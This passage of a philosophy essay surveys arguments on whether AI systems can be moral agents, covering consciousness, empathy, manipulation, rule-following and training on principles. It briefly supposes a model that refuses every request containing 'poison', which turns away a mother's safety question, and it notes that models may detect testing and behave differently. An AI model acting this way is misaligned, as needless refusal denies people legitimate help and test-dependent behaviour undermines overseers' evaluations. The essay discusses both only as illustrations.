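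Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. On her reading, Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he could not give this as his justification. If she is right, an action can have moral worth even when the agent cannot explain it and thinks it is wrong. Language models, by contrast, can explain at length why slavery is wrong, and they would do far better than Huck if we tested for moral agency by asking for explanations. But it is unclear whether their explanations have anything to do with how they act.

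### What psychopaths lack

Some people can state moral rules fluently but are not moved by them. Psychopaths often have normal or high intelligence but show no genuine guilt or remorse and no apparent sympathy for their victims. Véliz says they can report what other people think is right and wrong without any conviction of their own. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for how they are.

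If Levy is right, moral agency takes more than knowing the rules. It may also require empathy. Jeanette Kennett argued against this on the ground that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and judge morally. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, the tendency to share the feeling. On the evidence Aaltola uses, autistic people have difficulty with the cognitive kind but not the affective kind, while psychopaths show the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy, which no unfeeling machine could have.

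Semler points out that other explanations fit the same facts. Psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, in which case they are moral agents who act badly. Or they may fail to be moral agents because of deficits other than their lack of affective empathy, since many also have trouble governing their own behaviour rationally.

The comparison is also limited because psychopaths are sentient, meaning they can feel pleasure and pain, so they cannot show us what a being with no feelings would be missing. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency. She adds that the most callous psychopaths tend to be the most tolerant of pain, which may make them less sensitive to other people's pain. But this is a correlation, and tolerating pain well is very different from never feeling any.

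We also infer that psychopaths are unmoved by moral rules largely from what they do. They hurt people and show no regret. A language model that states the rule against poisoning and then refuses to help a poisoner gives us no such evidence. A sceptic who claims that the model is unmoved by morality needs other evidence.

### Arguments that machines cannot understand

Himma holds that moral agency depends on consciousness:

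1. A moral agent must be accountable, which requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong.
2. Both capacities presuppose consciousness, and praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.
3. Therefore a machine without consciousness is not a moral agent, however sophisticated its computations are.

The remark about pride and shame is plausible for punishment, since locking up a robot that feels nothing would achieve very little. But blame is also a judgement about what somebody did and a demand that she justify it, and it isn't obvious that only a being with feelings could meet that demand. Semler makes a similar distinction about praise. If the purpose of praise is to make someone happy, praising an unfeeling agent is pointless, but the agent could still be praiseworthy.

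Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). One is that nobody can reduce morality to a set of rules, so nobody can program moral judgement into a machine. Véliz gives the example of an engineer who might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The engineer could add an exception for vaccinations, but other cases would come up that she had not thought of. This is a serious problem for hand-written rules, but less clearly one for a trained network, whose developers do not have to write down the exceptions. Semler adds that if the difficulty is about rules, it has nothing to do with consciousness.

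Their other argument would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing:

1. Acting morally requires acting for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have certain psychological states, such as beliefs and desires, or be able to take something as a reason.
3. Machines have no such states or abilities.
4. Therefore machines cannot act for the right reasons.

Most of us would object to a soldier who attacks because he enjoys killing, even if he attacked only legitimate targets and never broke a rule. On this argument, a driverless car that brakes for a child has no motive at all, good or bad. The argument depends on the claim that machines lack beliefs and desires, but List would say that the car's representation of the child can play the role of a belief.

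Véliz goes further than Himma and says which conscious experiences matter. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise after hurting someone, and would feel nothing while doing so. Véliz thinks that algorithms are partial versions of such beings and argues that neither they nor moral zombies could be moral agents:

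1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things or understand what it means to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms and moral zombies cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. Therefore they are not moral agents.

Suppose you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, she says that a robot offering to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, and that the shopper's aching arms are not a reason for it. She concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents, which he recommended that engineers build, are impossible unless they are also full ethical agents with consciousness.

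Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that people can reprogram an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons, and that an algorithm cannot assess the goal it was built for. A language model can now decline a task on moral grounds, and its answer may change when a user gives it an argument. This does not refute her, because the model may still value nothing. But she can no longer cite the lack of such behaviour as evidence that it values nothing, so her case depends on the premise about pleasure and pain.

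She also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it isn't evidence about what machines understand. We could also blame both a machine and its maker, as we blame both a hired killer and his client.

### Adam and his father's life support

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) starts from an example about moral advice. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing for whatever is best for the greatest number, though in practice he often favoured his own family. Adam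 loves him and doesn't know what to do. He downloads an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its recommendation and sleeps well.

Sparrow thinks that Adam's reasoning is a caricature of moral thought. By contrast, there is nothing shallow about Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments because he struggles with compound interest. If the app is wrong, he can tell himself that he relied on the best information he had. Adam cannot console himself this way, because the decision about his father was his to make and any remorse will be about what he did.

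Sparrow is not saying that ethics is a matter of opinion. He thinks that Adam can get the answer wrong. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a calculation does not. From this he develops one argument about advice:

1. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's moral authority, which comes from the life she has led and the seriousness with which she speaks.
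2. Machines do not have lives of this kind, or faces and bodies that could express such seriousness.
3. Therefore machines have no moral authority and can advise us only as a book can.

He has another about action:

1. An agent acts ethically only if the decision is a decision *for* that agent, one that it could feel remorse about.
2. We can make sense of remorse only in a being whose life guilt could ruin or forgiveness transform, and whose expressions let us tell real remorse from false.
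3. Machines are not such beings.
4. Therefore machines cannot act ethically.

The argument about advice has little bearing on moral agency. A sheltered eighteen-year-old may have no moral authority about dying parents, but she is still responsible for what she does. The argument about remorse is more relevant, though it relies heavily on what we can recognise. Sparrow thinks that nothing a machine produced could remove our doubt about its inner states, and that it makes no sense to attribute remorse without a workable distinction between true and false remorse. Somebody could reply that a machine might have a state we cannot verify. Sparrow's Wittgensteinian answer is that we see other people's emotions in their faces rather than infer them from evidence. Readers who do not share this view of other minds have much less reason to accept his conclusion.

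*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) gives a different version of the story, in which an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide about his father, and time is running out. He considers flipping a coin, then wonders who knew his father best and realises that he did. Nobody knows Adam as well as Hal, so he asks Hal which decision would best reflect his own values and his father's. Adam accepts that he alone will be responsible, and he does not seem foolish in this version.

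The revised story shows that Sparrow's example owes much of its force to Adam's laziness and the impersonal app, but not that Hal is a moral agent. Hal predicts what fits Adam's values and may have none of its own, as Gogoshin acknowledges. If Adam were selfish, Hal's advice might fit his values accurately and still be terrible.

Gogoshin also argues that most human wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness, impulsiveness and inattention, not from ignorance of what is right, and that it is unclear whether machines would have these failings. Remorse reforms people who have behaved badly, and imagining guilt deters others, but a machine might detect what matters morally and act on it without these feelings. If Hal could follow its own advice, Gogoshin sees no reason to rule out future machines like it as moral agents. This removes one objection to their agency but gives no reason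 to think they have it.

### Whether the required capacities need consciousness

Semler gives the most systematic reply to the consciousness requirement. She imagines building a robot with every capacity that moral agency needs except consciousness, and asks whether it would lack anything important. By consciousness she means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. She accepts that a moral agent needs "access consciousness", which means only that information in one part of the system is available for reasoning and memory elsewhere.

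On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler first asks whether these states must be felt. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, yet a traveller can act on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without any accompanying feeling. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler answers that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, the pleasure and the desire are different things.

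The people in all these examples are conscious in general, so a critic could say that an unfelt desire counts as a desire only because it is connected to things the person does feel. Whether existing machines have beliefs and desires is a further question. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act, and find that language models may meet important conditions set by prominent theories of both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words a literal meaning. If they are right, a model that outputs "I won't help, because someone would get hurt" has not given a reason.

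A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Semler sets a demanding standard for having a concept, which is being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should probably be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention.

Pain is the most difficult concept for Semler's view, since an unfeeling robot would not know what pain is like. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He thinks a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means, just as a blind woman with a device that detects the frequency of light would miss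 part of what "red" means. Semler replies that the woman has the concept of red even if her grasp of it is incomplete. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) supports this reply. It allows that a thinker with no senses may not fully master sensory concepts but argues that such a thinker can possess them in part, for example by relying on how other speakers use the words.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can get home faster by a route on which he would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the faster route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a person who has trouble reading faces may know that another person's pain is a reason to stop, but fail to notice the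 pain.

Véliz says that an agent must also *feel* the pull of a reason to change course because of it. Semler agrees that feelings often guide us, and that without them we might be too slow to notice what matters. But we also make moral decisions when we feel no pull, or when our feelings pull us the wrong way. If we learned that someone had made a series of sensitive and flexible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

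The six abilities that Hills listed for moral understanding are all abilities to reason and explain, and none of them obviously requires experience. Semler adds that we often understand wrongs we have not experienced. A person who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that somebody is one. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can hardly imagine what its suffering is like. Having been sad does not make someone understand depression, so extrapolating from our own feelings is less reliable than it seems.

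These examples work well against the idea that we must have had the same experience as the victim, but Véliz does not hold that view. She thinks someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is. Semler admits that everyone in her examples has this basic acquaintance with suffering. She also admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that there could be one is partly speculative.

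Suppose a machine lacks this basic acquaintance and knows every fact about burns except how they feel. It knows how much people will give up to avoid a burn, so it can weigh one against a broken promise as accurately as we can. But if burning someone is wrong mainly because of how it feels, the machine has to rely on other people for the central part of the explanation, rather like the boy who accepts his mother's word about the diary. This is a reason to side with Véliz about cruelty, but a much weaker one about cheating or breaking a promise, where the wrong depends less directly on how anything feels. An unfeeling machine might therefore understand some moral demands better than others.

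Another question is why an unfeeling agent would do what is right. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone to act morally. Semler can accept this, because her agent has desires as well as beliefs. It can desire that other people be well off without wincing at the thought of their pain. She points out that most philosophers already reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. If a person can help a stranger simply because it is right, then something other than the prospect of feeling good can motivate moral action.

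She does not claim that any present system qualifies. Simple chatbots do not, and she expects the necessary capacities to be hard to build, especially without the help that consciousness gives humans. She accepts that her argument will not persuade those who think moral responsibility is essentially about emotions. For everyone else, she thinks the burden of proof now falls on defenders of the consciousness requirement, who must say exactly what a non-conscious agent would lack. The example of the burn is one attempt to do so.

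### Acting from a principle

Kant thought that moral agents were free and rational beings who give the moral law to themselves, which may seem to count against machines being moral agents. But he also thought that morality should not depend on feelings, and two recent papers use parts of his theory.

*Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) is about maxims, the principles on which people act. An example is "When I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back." Kant's test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same maxim. She could not will this one, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them and she could not borrow anything.

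The result depends on what goes into the maxim. Breaking a promise because it has become inconvenient is different from breaking one that somebody extracted with threats. Kantians say that practical judgement tells us which facts are morally relevant and so belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu argues that transformer models lack practical judgement but have a functional equivalent, because they are sensitive to context. When a transformer processes a word, it weighs the words around it, so it can represent "promise" differently if "at knifepoint" appears in the same sentence.

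This is a reason to think that transformers can take relevant facts into account. Practical judgement also requires ignoring irrelevant facts, and sensitivity to context does not guarantee that, because the same mechanism lets a model respond to the politeness of a question or the order of the options. Experiments have to settle whether models attend to the right features. Sanwoolu does not claim that models are moral agents. In *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (Niccum, 2025), she compares them to children who learn honesty by copying adults before they are fully formed moral agents.

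In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an unfeeling machine could act *from* a principle and not merely in accordance with it. They interpret the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens must have a sense of justice, which includes a desire to act from fair principles. Rawls contrasted such citizens with people who comply only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this contrast depends on how reliable the commitment is, not how it feels. We can test whether a shopkeeper acts from honesty by seeing what he does when he could cheat a child safely and profitably, and an unfeeling machine could pass a test like this.

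A reliable commitment can still rest on the wrong reason. A shopkeeper who believes that God punishes every cheat will be honest even when no customer could catch him. Suppose a language model refuses every request that contains the word "poison". It will reliably turn away poisoners, but it will also turn away a mother who asks which of her garden plants could poison her toddler. Helping the poisoner is wrong because someone might be harmed, but the model refuses because of a word. By Arpaly's standard, its refusals have no moral worth.

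To detect the difference, we have to vary the reason and the word separately. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that this is easier with machines, since researchers can run the same system through many versions of a situation but cannot do this with a person. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which complicates the results. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that current systems have a sense of justice as Rawls fully defines it, but they see no barrier in principle. They also observe that Kant thought we could never be certain of our own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's.

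### Understanding without sentience

If understanding does not have to involve feeling, it might consist in knowing how to reason with concepts. The philosopher Ryan Simonelli defends this view, called inferentialism, in *Sapience Without Sentience* (2026). For example, someone who understands "promise" knows that a person who has promised to come owes an explanation if she stays away. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) discusses the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who distinguishes sapient creatures, which use concepts in reasoning, from creatures that are merely sentient. Simonelli argues that a language model could be sapient without being sentient.

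This would answer the objection that machines cannot grasp moral concepts, but not the objection that they are unmoved by them, because a psychopath may also know exactly what follows from making a promise without caring.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for understanding inside the network. They treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected and describe three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects many different descriptions of one thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects these concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a compact rule that unifies many facts, so it no longer has to memorise them one by one.

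Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model processed references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in different languages and even in pictures. The pattern reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. To test whether it affected the model's answers, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern was therefore one of the causes of what the model wrote.

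This evidence concerns bridges, not morality, but the method suits the problem of the poisoner and the worried mother. If researchers found a pattern that represented the danger to a victim, they could suppress it and see whether the model still refused to help the poisoner. If the model then stopped refusing, that would be evidence that it had been responding to the danger. That result would not show that the model cared about the victim in Véliz's sense, since Beckmann and Queloz describe how a network organises information.

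They also found that sophisticated mechanisms exist in the same model alongside crude ones, such as memorised passages and shortcuts based on superficial correlations. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task instead of whether language models understand things in general. A model might refuse to help a poisoner because of the danger to the victim, but refuse to help someone read his sister's diary only because the request resembles others it learned to refuse.

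## Whether being programmed or trained rules out moral agency

Even if researchers established that a language model refuses to help a poisoner because of the danger to the victim, a critic could say that the model only does what its makers put into it. This objection can mean that the machine's dispositions came from someone else, that its makers gave it those dispositions to serve their own purposes, or that it runs on rules, which are too simple to capture morality. An answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others. For instance, a network that learns from examples may not depend on written rules, but its developers still chose the examples.

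### Manipulated people

The objection that being programmed or trained rules out moral agency draws on thought experiments about manipulated humans. In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele described two professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their psychology is now the same in every relevant way. Autonomy here means governing oneself by one's own values. When engineers call a car autonomous, they mean only that it operates without a human controller.

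Derk Pereboom's example is a man called Plum who kills someone called White for selfish reasons. Plum can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire makes him kill. In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists manipulate Plum at the time of the killing. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing had the same effect, and in the fourth Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no step from one case to the next makes enough difference to change this. The general argument is:

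1. A person whom others manipulate into an action is not responsible for it, even if he acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons.
2. There is no relevant difference between him and an ordinary person whose actions are the inevitable result of the past and the laws of nature.
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, ordinary people are not responsible either.

Compatibilists have two replies, which the philosopher Michael McKenna called hard-line and soft-line. Harry Frankfurt took the hard line and rejected the first premise. He thought if a person identifies with the desires behind her actions, it doesn't matter how she came to have them. On this view, Beth is responsible. Mele took the soft line on Beth and rejected the second premise, because an ordinary person's history is different from Beth's.

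John Martin Fischer combines the two. He thinks that Plum is not responsible if the neuroscientists interfere with him as an adult, but can be if they program him from the start, because the way he reasons is then his own. Machines are much more like the Plum who was programmed from the start than like Beth, since nobody erased a machine's earlier values to make room for its present ones.

### Robots as manipulated agents

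Critics of robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this exchange by granting robots every capacity that moral agency could require, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible, because of how it got them:

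1. A value is authentically an agent's own only if it is not a compelled value, or if the agent arranged the compulsion.
2. A value is compelled if others engineered it into the agent before she had any control over her mental life, and her psychology prevents her from ever getting rid of it.
3. Some of a robot's basic values are like this.
4. Therefore those values are not the robot's own, and this undermines its responsibility for the actions that stem from them.

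In their view, learning does not make a robot autonomous. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, a formula that scores the results of its behaviour, and without one it would have no motivation to learn. Somebody else has to write the formula, and the robot cannot discard it. Their later paper *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) uses the same account of autonomy.

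The point about reward functions fits language models less well. The score changes the model's weights during training, but the finished model does not have to aim at a high score, just as a woman whose parents praised her good manners may stay polite long after she stops wanting praise. However, a finished model cannot change its own weights, so if a user persuades it of something, the change usually does not carry over to the next conversation.

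A more serious problem is that humans also have values they cannot get rid of. Most parents could not stop wanting their children to live, and nobody chose to like sugar. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot reply that these values came from evolution rather than an engineer, because they say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. They could say that such values control less of a human's behaviour than of a robot's, but then the difference between humans and robots would be a matter of degree.

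In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that we should not blame machines, because they lack control over how they choose. Courtenage compares them with companies, which we blame for acts such as dumping chemicals in a river, although companies are not conscious. A machine can also represent the world, rank its options and use a concept of harm, but Courtenage does not think this is enough to justify blaming it.

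Suppose Xavier secretly blocks all of Yusuf's options except those that hurt Zoe. Yusuf may still be responsible, because hurting Zoe might be what he wants to do. But if Xavier tampers with Yusuf's mind so that he cannot conceive of doing anything else, Yusuf is not responsible. Courtenage argues that designers control a machine in this second way. They need to be confident that it will achieve their purpose, so they determine its goals as well as its options. He compares this to what Robert Kane called covert nonconstraining control, in which people do what they want but others have secretly arranged what they want.

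Courtenage says that adding randomness would not free the machine, because its designers would have chosen to add it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not free it either, because it would judge any change by standards that came from the original design. People design companies too, but a company has human members whose values come from outside the design. For example, a board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about rivers.

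Courtenage concedes that a robot might be free enough to be responsible if its design constrained it only weakly, for example by giving it the general goal of making people happy and leaving it to learn from them how to do so. He compares this to the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that people can act freely despite the influence of others, as long as that influence stays below some threshold. He does not say where the threshold is for machines.

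Courtenage argues that companies can be responsible because only total manipulation excuses an agent. Probably no one has total control over a language model either. Much of what the model does comes from text by millions of people who had no plans for it, and its developers often discover behaviour they never intended. But incomplete control does not show that the model has a will of its own, because the people who wrote the text are not members of the model as directors are members of a board.

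### The comparison with upbringing

Humans also get their first values without choosing them, from their genes, their parents and the people around them. If getting values this way rules out moral agency, no human is a moral agent. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that what matters is the *kind* of outside influence, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to upbringing. They therefore need to identify a difference between engineering and upbringing that affects responsibility.

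One candidate is the capacity to revise one's values. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's outlook and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he begins to feel uncomfortable about the killing, goes through an identity crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine this happening to a robot. But the son judged his father's values by something else in him, perhaps a sympathy for other people that he had not chosen either. Courtenage objects that machines that rewrite themselves can only judge their design by standards that come from the same design. That objection would apply to the son as well.

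An engineer might also build some of this capacity to revise values. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley describes what he calls "machine guilt". When other people blamed the robot, it would represent what it did as wrong, represent how serious the wrong was, and change how it evaluates similar actions. It would not have to feel anything. Cogley thinks such robots are a long way off but possible in principle. If they are possible, the capacity to revise values does not separate humans from machines in general. An agent also has or lacks this capacity now, whatever its history, so anyone who thinks the capacity is what matters cannot also hold that a robot's history disqualifies it.

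Another candidate is a history of one's own choices. According to Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person comes to own the process behind her actions partly by learning to see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and as a fair target of praise and blame. A child chooses her friends, breaks a promise, sees what happens and comes to care about different things, so her choices help to form the values she has as an adult. Reinforcement learning is a little like this, because the model's own answers lead to changes in it. But the developers choose the tasks and the scoring method, and the changes usually stop before the model goes on sale.

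The most promising of the proposed differences is that people have a history of making decisions and learning from them. This explains why we hold adults more responsible than small children, although both started with values they did not choose. However, it counts against a machine only until the machine has enough of this history. A robot that spent twenty years making and learning from its own decisions might have as much history as a young adult.

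A machine may be no less responsible for its behavior just because its designer intended it. In another of Mele's examples, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote in a deterministic universe because she knows it will grow into a man called Ernie who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and deliberates well, and Mele thinks compatibilists should regard him as free and responsible. Fischer asks what would change if Diana had put the same atoms together by accident. Ernie would have had the same life and made the same decisions for the same reasons, so it is hard to see how her intention could make him less responsible.

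Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that intentions are irrelevant but thinks it matters whether another *agent* is the source of what someone does. The argument uses Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a causal source, which is the earlier factor that an action depends on most reliably across different circumstances. When a woman goes home from work, many things contribute, including the bus, but the causal source is normally her own decision. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source. Ordinary people can still be autonomous under this test, because other people are the causal source of only some of what they do. Most artificial systems fail it, because they would have acted differently if their designers had wanted something else. Gudmunsen suggests that machines might pass if they evolved under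 conditions that left their behaviour to natural forces.

This theory has some strange consequences. Gudmunsen accepts that if Beth got Ann's values from a freak electrical field instead of from the dean's brainwashers, she would satisfy the historical condition for autonomy, even though nothing else about her would be different. The theory also seems to make a machine's autonomy depend on how poorly its developers control its values. If a company could reliably give its models exactly the values it wanted, the company's actions would be the causal source of what the models did. A company whose training methods had unpredictable results would have a better chance of producing an autonomous model. Gudmunsen has since taken a more favourable view of design, arguing in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility,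 though some theories make such agents much harder to build.

Being made to serve someone else's purpose does not in itself excuse a machine from moral responsibility. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that it would be manipulative to create artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans, because their makers would leave them only one realistic way to live. Creating them this way may well wrong them, but they could still be responsible if they stole from their employers. Similarly, a couple might have a daughter because they want somebody to take over the family bakery. Their purpose does not excuse her if she cheats the customers, although she would begin to have an excuse if they had raised her to be incapable of thinking about anything except the bakery's profits.

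### Whether rules can capture morality

The objection about rules concerns what a machine can do, not where its abilities came from. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser call morality codifiable if the true moral theory could be expressed as universal rules that someone with no moral education could competently apply in any situation. Many philosophers think morality isn't codifiable. "Keep your promises" has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions, so a person needs judgement to see which considerations matter in a particular case. Purves and colleagues deny that machines have this judgement. They draw on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who said that what a computer does must be either arbitrary or strictly governed by rules.

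Cogley replies that this picture of AI is out of date. A program that learns chess from experience learns to respond to factors such as the safety of the king, although nobody has written a rule for every position. The engineer Noah Goodall proposed a similar approach for cars. People would score the outcomes of real and simulated crashes as morally better or worse, and a network would learn from the scores.

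A critic can answer that a trained network still follows a rule, because it is a fixed set of calculations, even if there are billions of them. A clerk who knew nothing about morality could work through them with pencil and paper, given enough time. In this sense, a network that always gave the right answer would show that morality is codifiable. The critic therefore has to claim that no possible calculation could match good human judgement, which is much harder to defend than the claim that no list of principles could. It would also imply that even a simulation of a human brain, which a computer might in principle be able to run, could not match that judgement.

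Gudmunsen tries to answer the objection with an imaginary Moral Decision Machine. Its designers have collected detailed records of human moral decisions in almost every kind of situation. When the machine faces a hostage-taker, it finds a past case that matches in all relevant respects and does what the human negotiator did. If the situation changes, it searches again. It might negotiate patiently for an hour and then decide to storm the building, because the negotiator in the second case was more aggressive than the one in the first. Gudmunsen argues that the machine would still respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, without any moral rules.

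The words "all relevant respects" are the difficulty, because no two hostage situations are identical. Something has to determine that the hostage's illness matters and the colour of the door does not. Making such distinctions is a large part of what we mean by moral judgement, and in this example the designers have to make them. A neural network instead learns from its examples which similarities matter, but it can learn the wrong ones, like the imagined model that refused every request containing the word "poison". Whether learning from examples produces good judgement therefore depends on how the network handles cases unlike its examples.

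### Taking moral verdicts from others

Gudmunsen does not think the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent, because it defers to other people about what is right. Alison Hills gives an example of this kind of deference. Eleanor enjoys meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking further about them, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Many philosophers think something has gone wrong here, although it would be fine for Eleanor to believe her friend about the time of a train.

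Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with Eleanor's reliance on someone else's moral judgment. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding and so might fail to realise that eating chicken is wrong too. Others say it is very difficult to know whom to trust about morality. Andreas Mogensen thinks the problem is authenticity, because the values we live by should express who we are. Gudmunsen thinks the first two criticisms don't apply to the machine. It responds to moral reasons, and because it has no other way to detect them, it is as entitled to rely on people as a blind person is to rely on directions. But it does not act on values of its own, so if Mogensen is right, it is not autonomous or responsible. Gudmunsen suggests that the same may be true of systems that learn from human feedback, and that language models may be a borderline case.

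Gudmunsen is too generous about understanding. Elsewhere in the argument, Gudmunsen allows that the machine may be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons it responds to. If so, it lacks the same abilities that Hills says Eleanor lacks.

Extending the criticism of moral deference to machine learning is also too quick. Critics usually make an exception for children, who have to learn morality from somebody, and what matters is what they do with it later. Eleanor, who took her view about meat from a friend, could make it her own by asking for the reasons, thinking them through and working out what they imply about chicken or leather. The question is whether a trained model can do something similar or still only predicts what people would say. Delphi looks closer to deference, since its developers trained it to match people's labels. A model does more than repeat verdicts if it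 applies a reason to cases nobody labelled and identifies cases where the reason does not apply.

### Training models on the reasons for principles

In the October 2026 version of the Model Spec and in *Claude's constitution*, OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Askell and Carlsmith, with contributions from several Claude models, wrote the constitution to set out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its language model Claude. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It thinks rules are most useful when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model, so it keeps some absolute prohibitions. For everything else, it compares Claude to an experienced senior professional,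 whom we trust to work without a rigid checklist. Anthropic explains its reasoning because it wants Claude to understand it and "ideally agree" with it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand *why* the company wants them to behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations.

The constitution also uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because Claude learned from human text. Somebody had to translate "disproportionate" into quantities before Ronald Arkin's weapon could apply the rule. A language model has already learned how people use such words, so its developers can write "care" without defining it.

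These documents weaken the objection about rules, since neither company expects to cover every case in writing. But they show what the companies are aiming for, not whether the models have good judgement. Training on reasons could also help answer the objection about deference. A model that has learned only to refuse requests about poison has no basis for deciding what to do when a mother asks about her garden plants, but one that has learned that the point is to prevent harm can work out that it should help her. It can also notice when a rule does not serve its purpose, which is a first step towards criticising the rule.

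The complaint about origins is harder to answer in this way, because the developers choose the reasons too. If Claude agrees with Anthropic's reasons after being trained on them, its agreement is not independent evidence that the values are its own. Beth also agreed with her new values after the brainwashing. Someone who thinks that her history deprives her of autonomy will say the same about Claude, however good the reasons are, while someone who follows Frankfurt will say that the history never mattered. Explaining a purpose to a model also doesn't remove the purpose, so a model built to be helpful has something in common with Chomanski's artificial servants, even if it understands why help is valuable.

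Developers could test whether a model's agreement with its principles is evidence that it can assess reasons. They could train one copy of the model on sound reasons for good principles and another copy, by the same method, on poor reasons for bad ones. If both copies came to agree equally readily, their agreement would show only that the training had worked. If the second copy kept finding fault with the reasons it was given, that would be some evidence that the model can assess reasons as well as absorb them. Its standards for doing so would come from human text, but the soldier's son also had to get his standards from somewhere.

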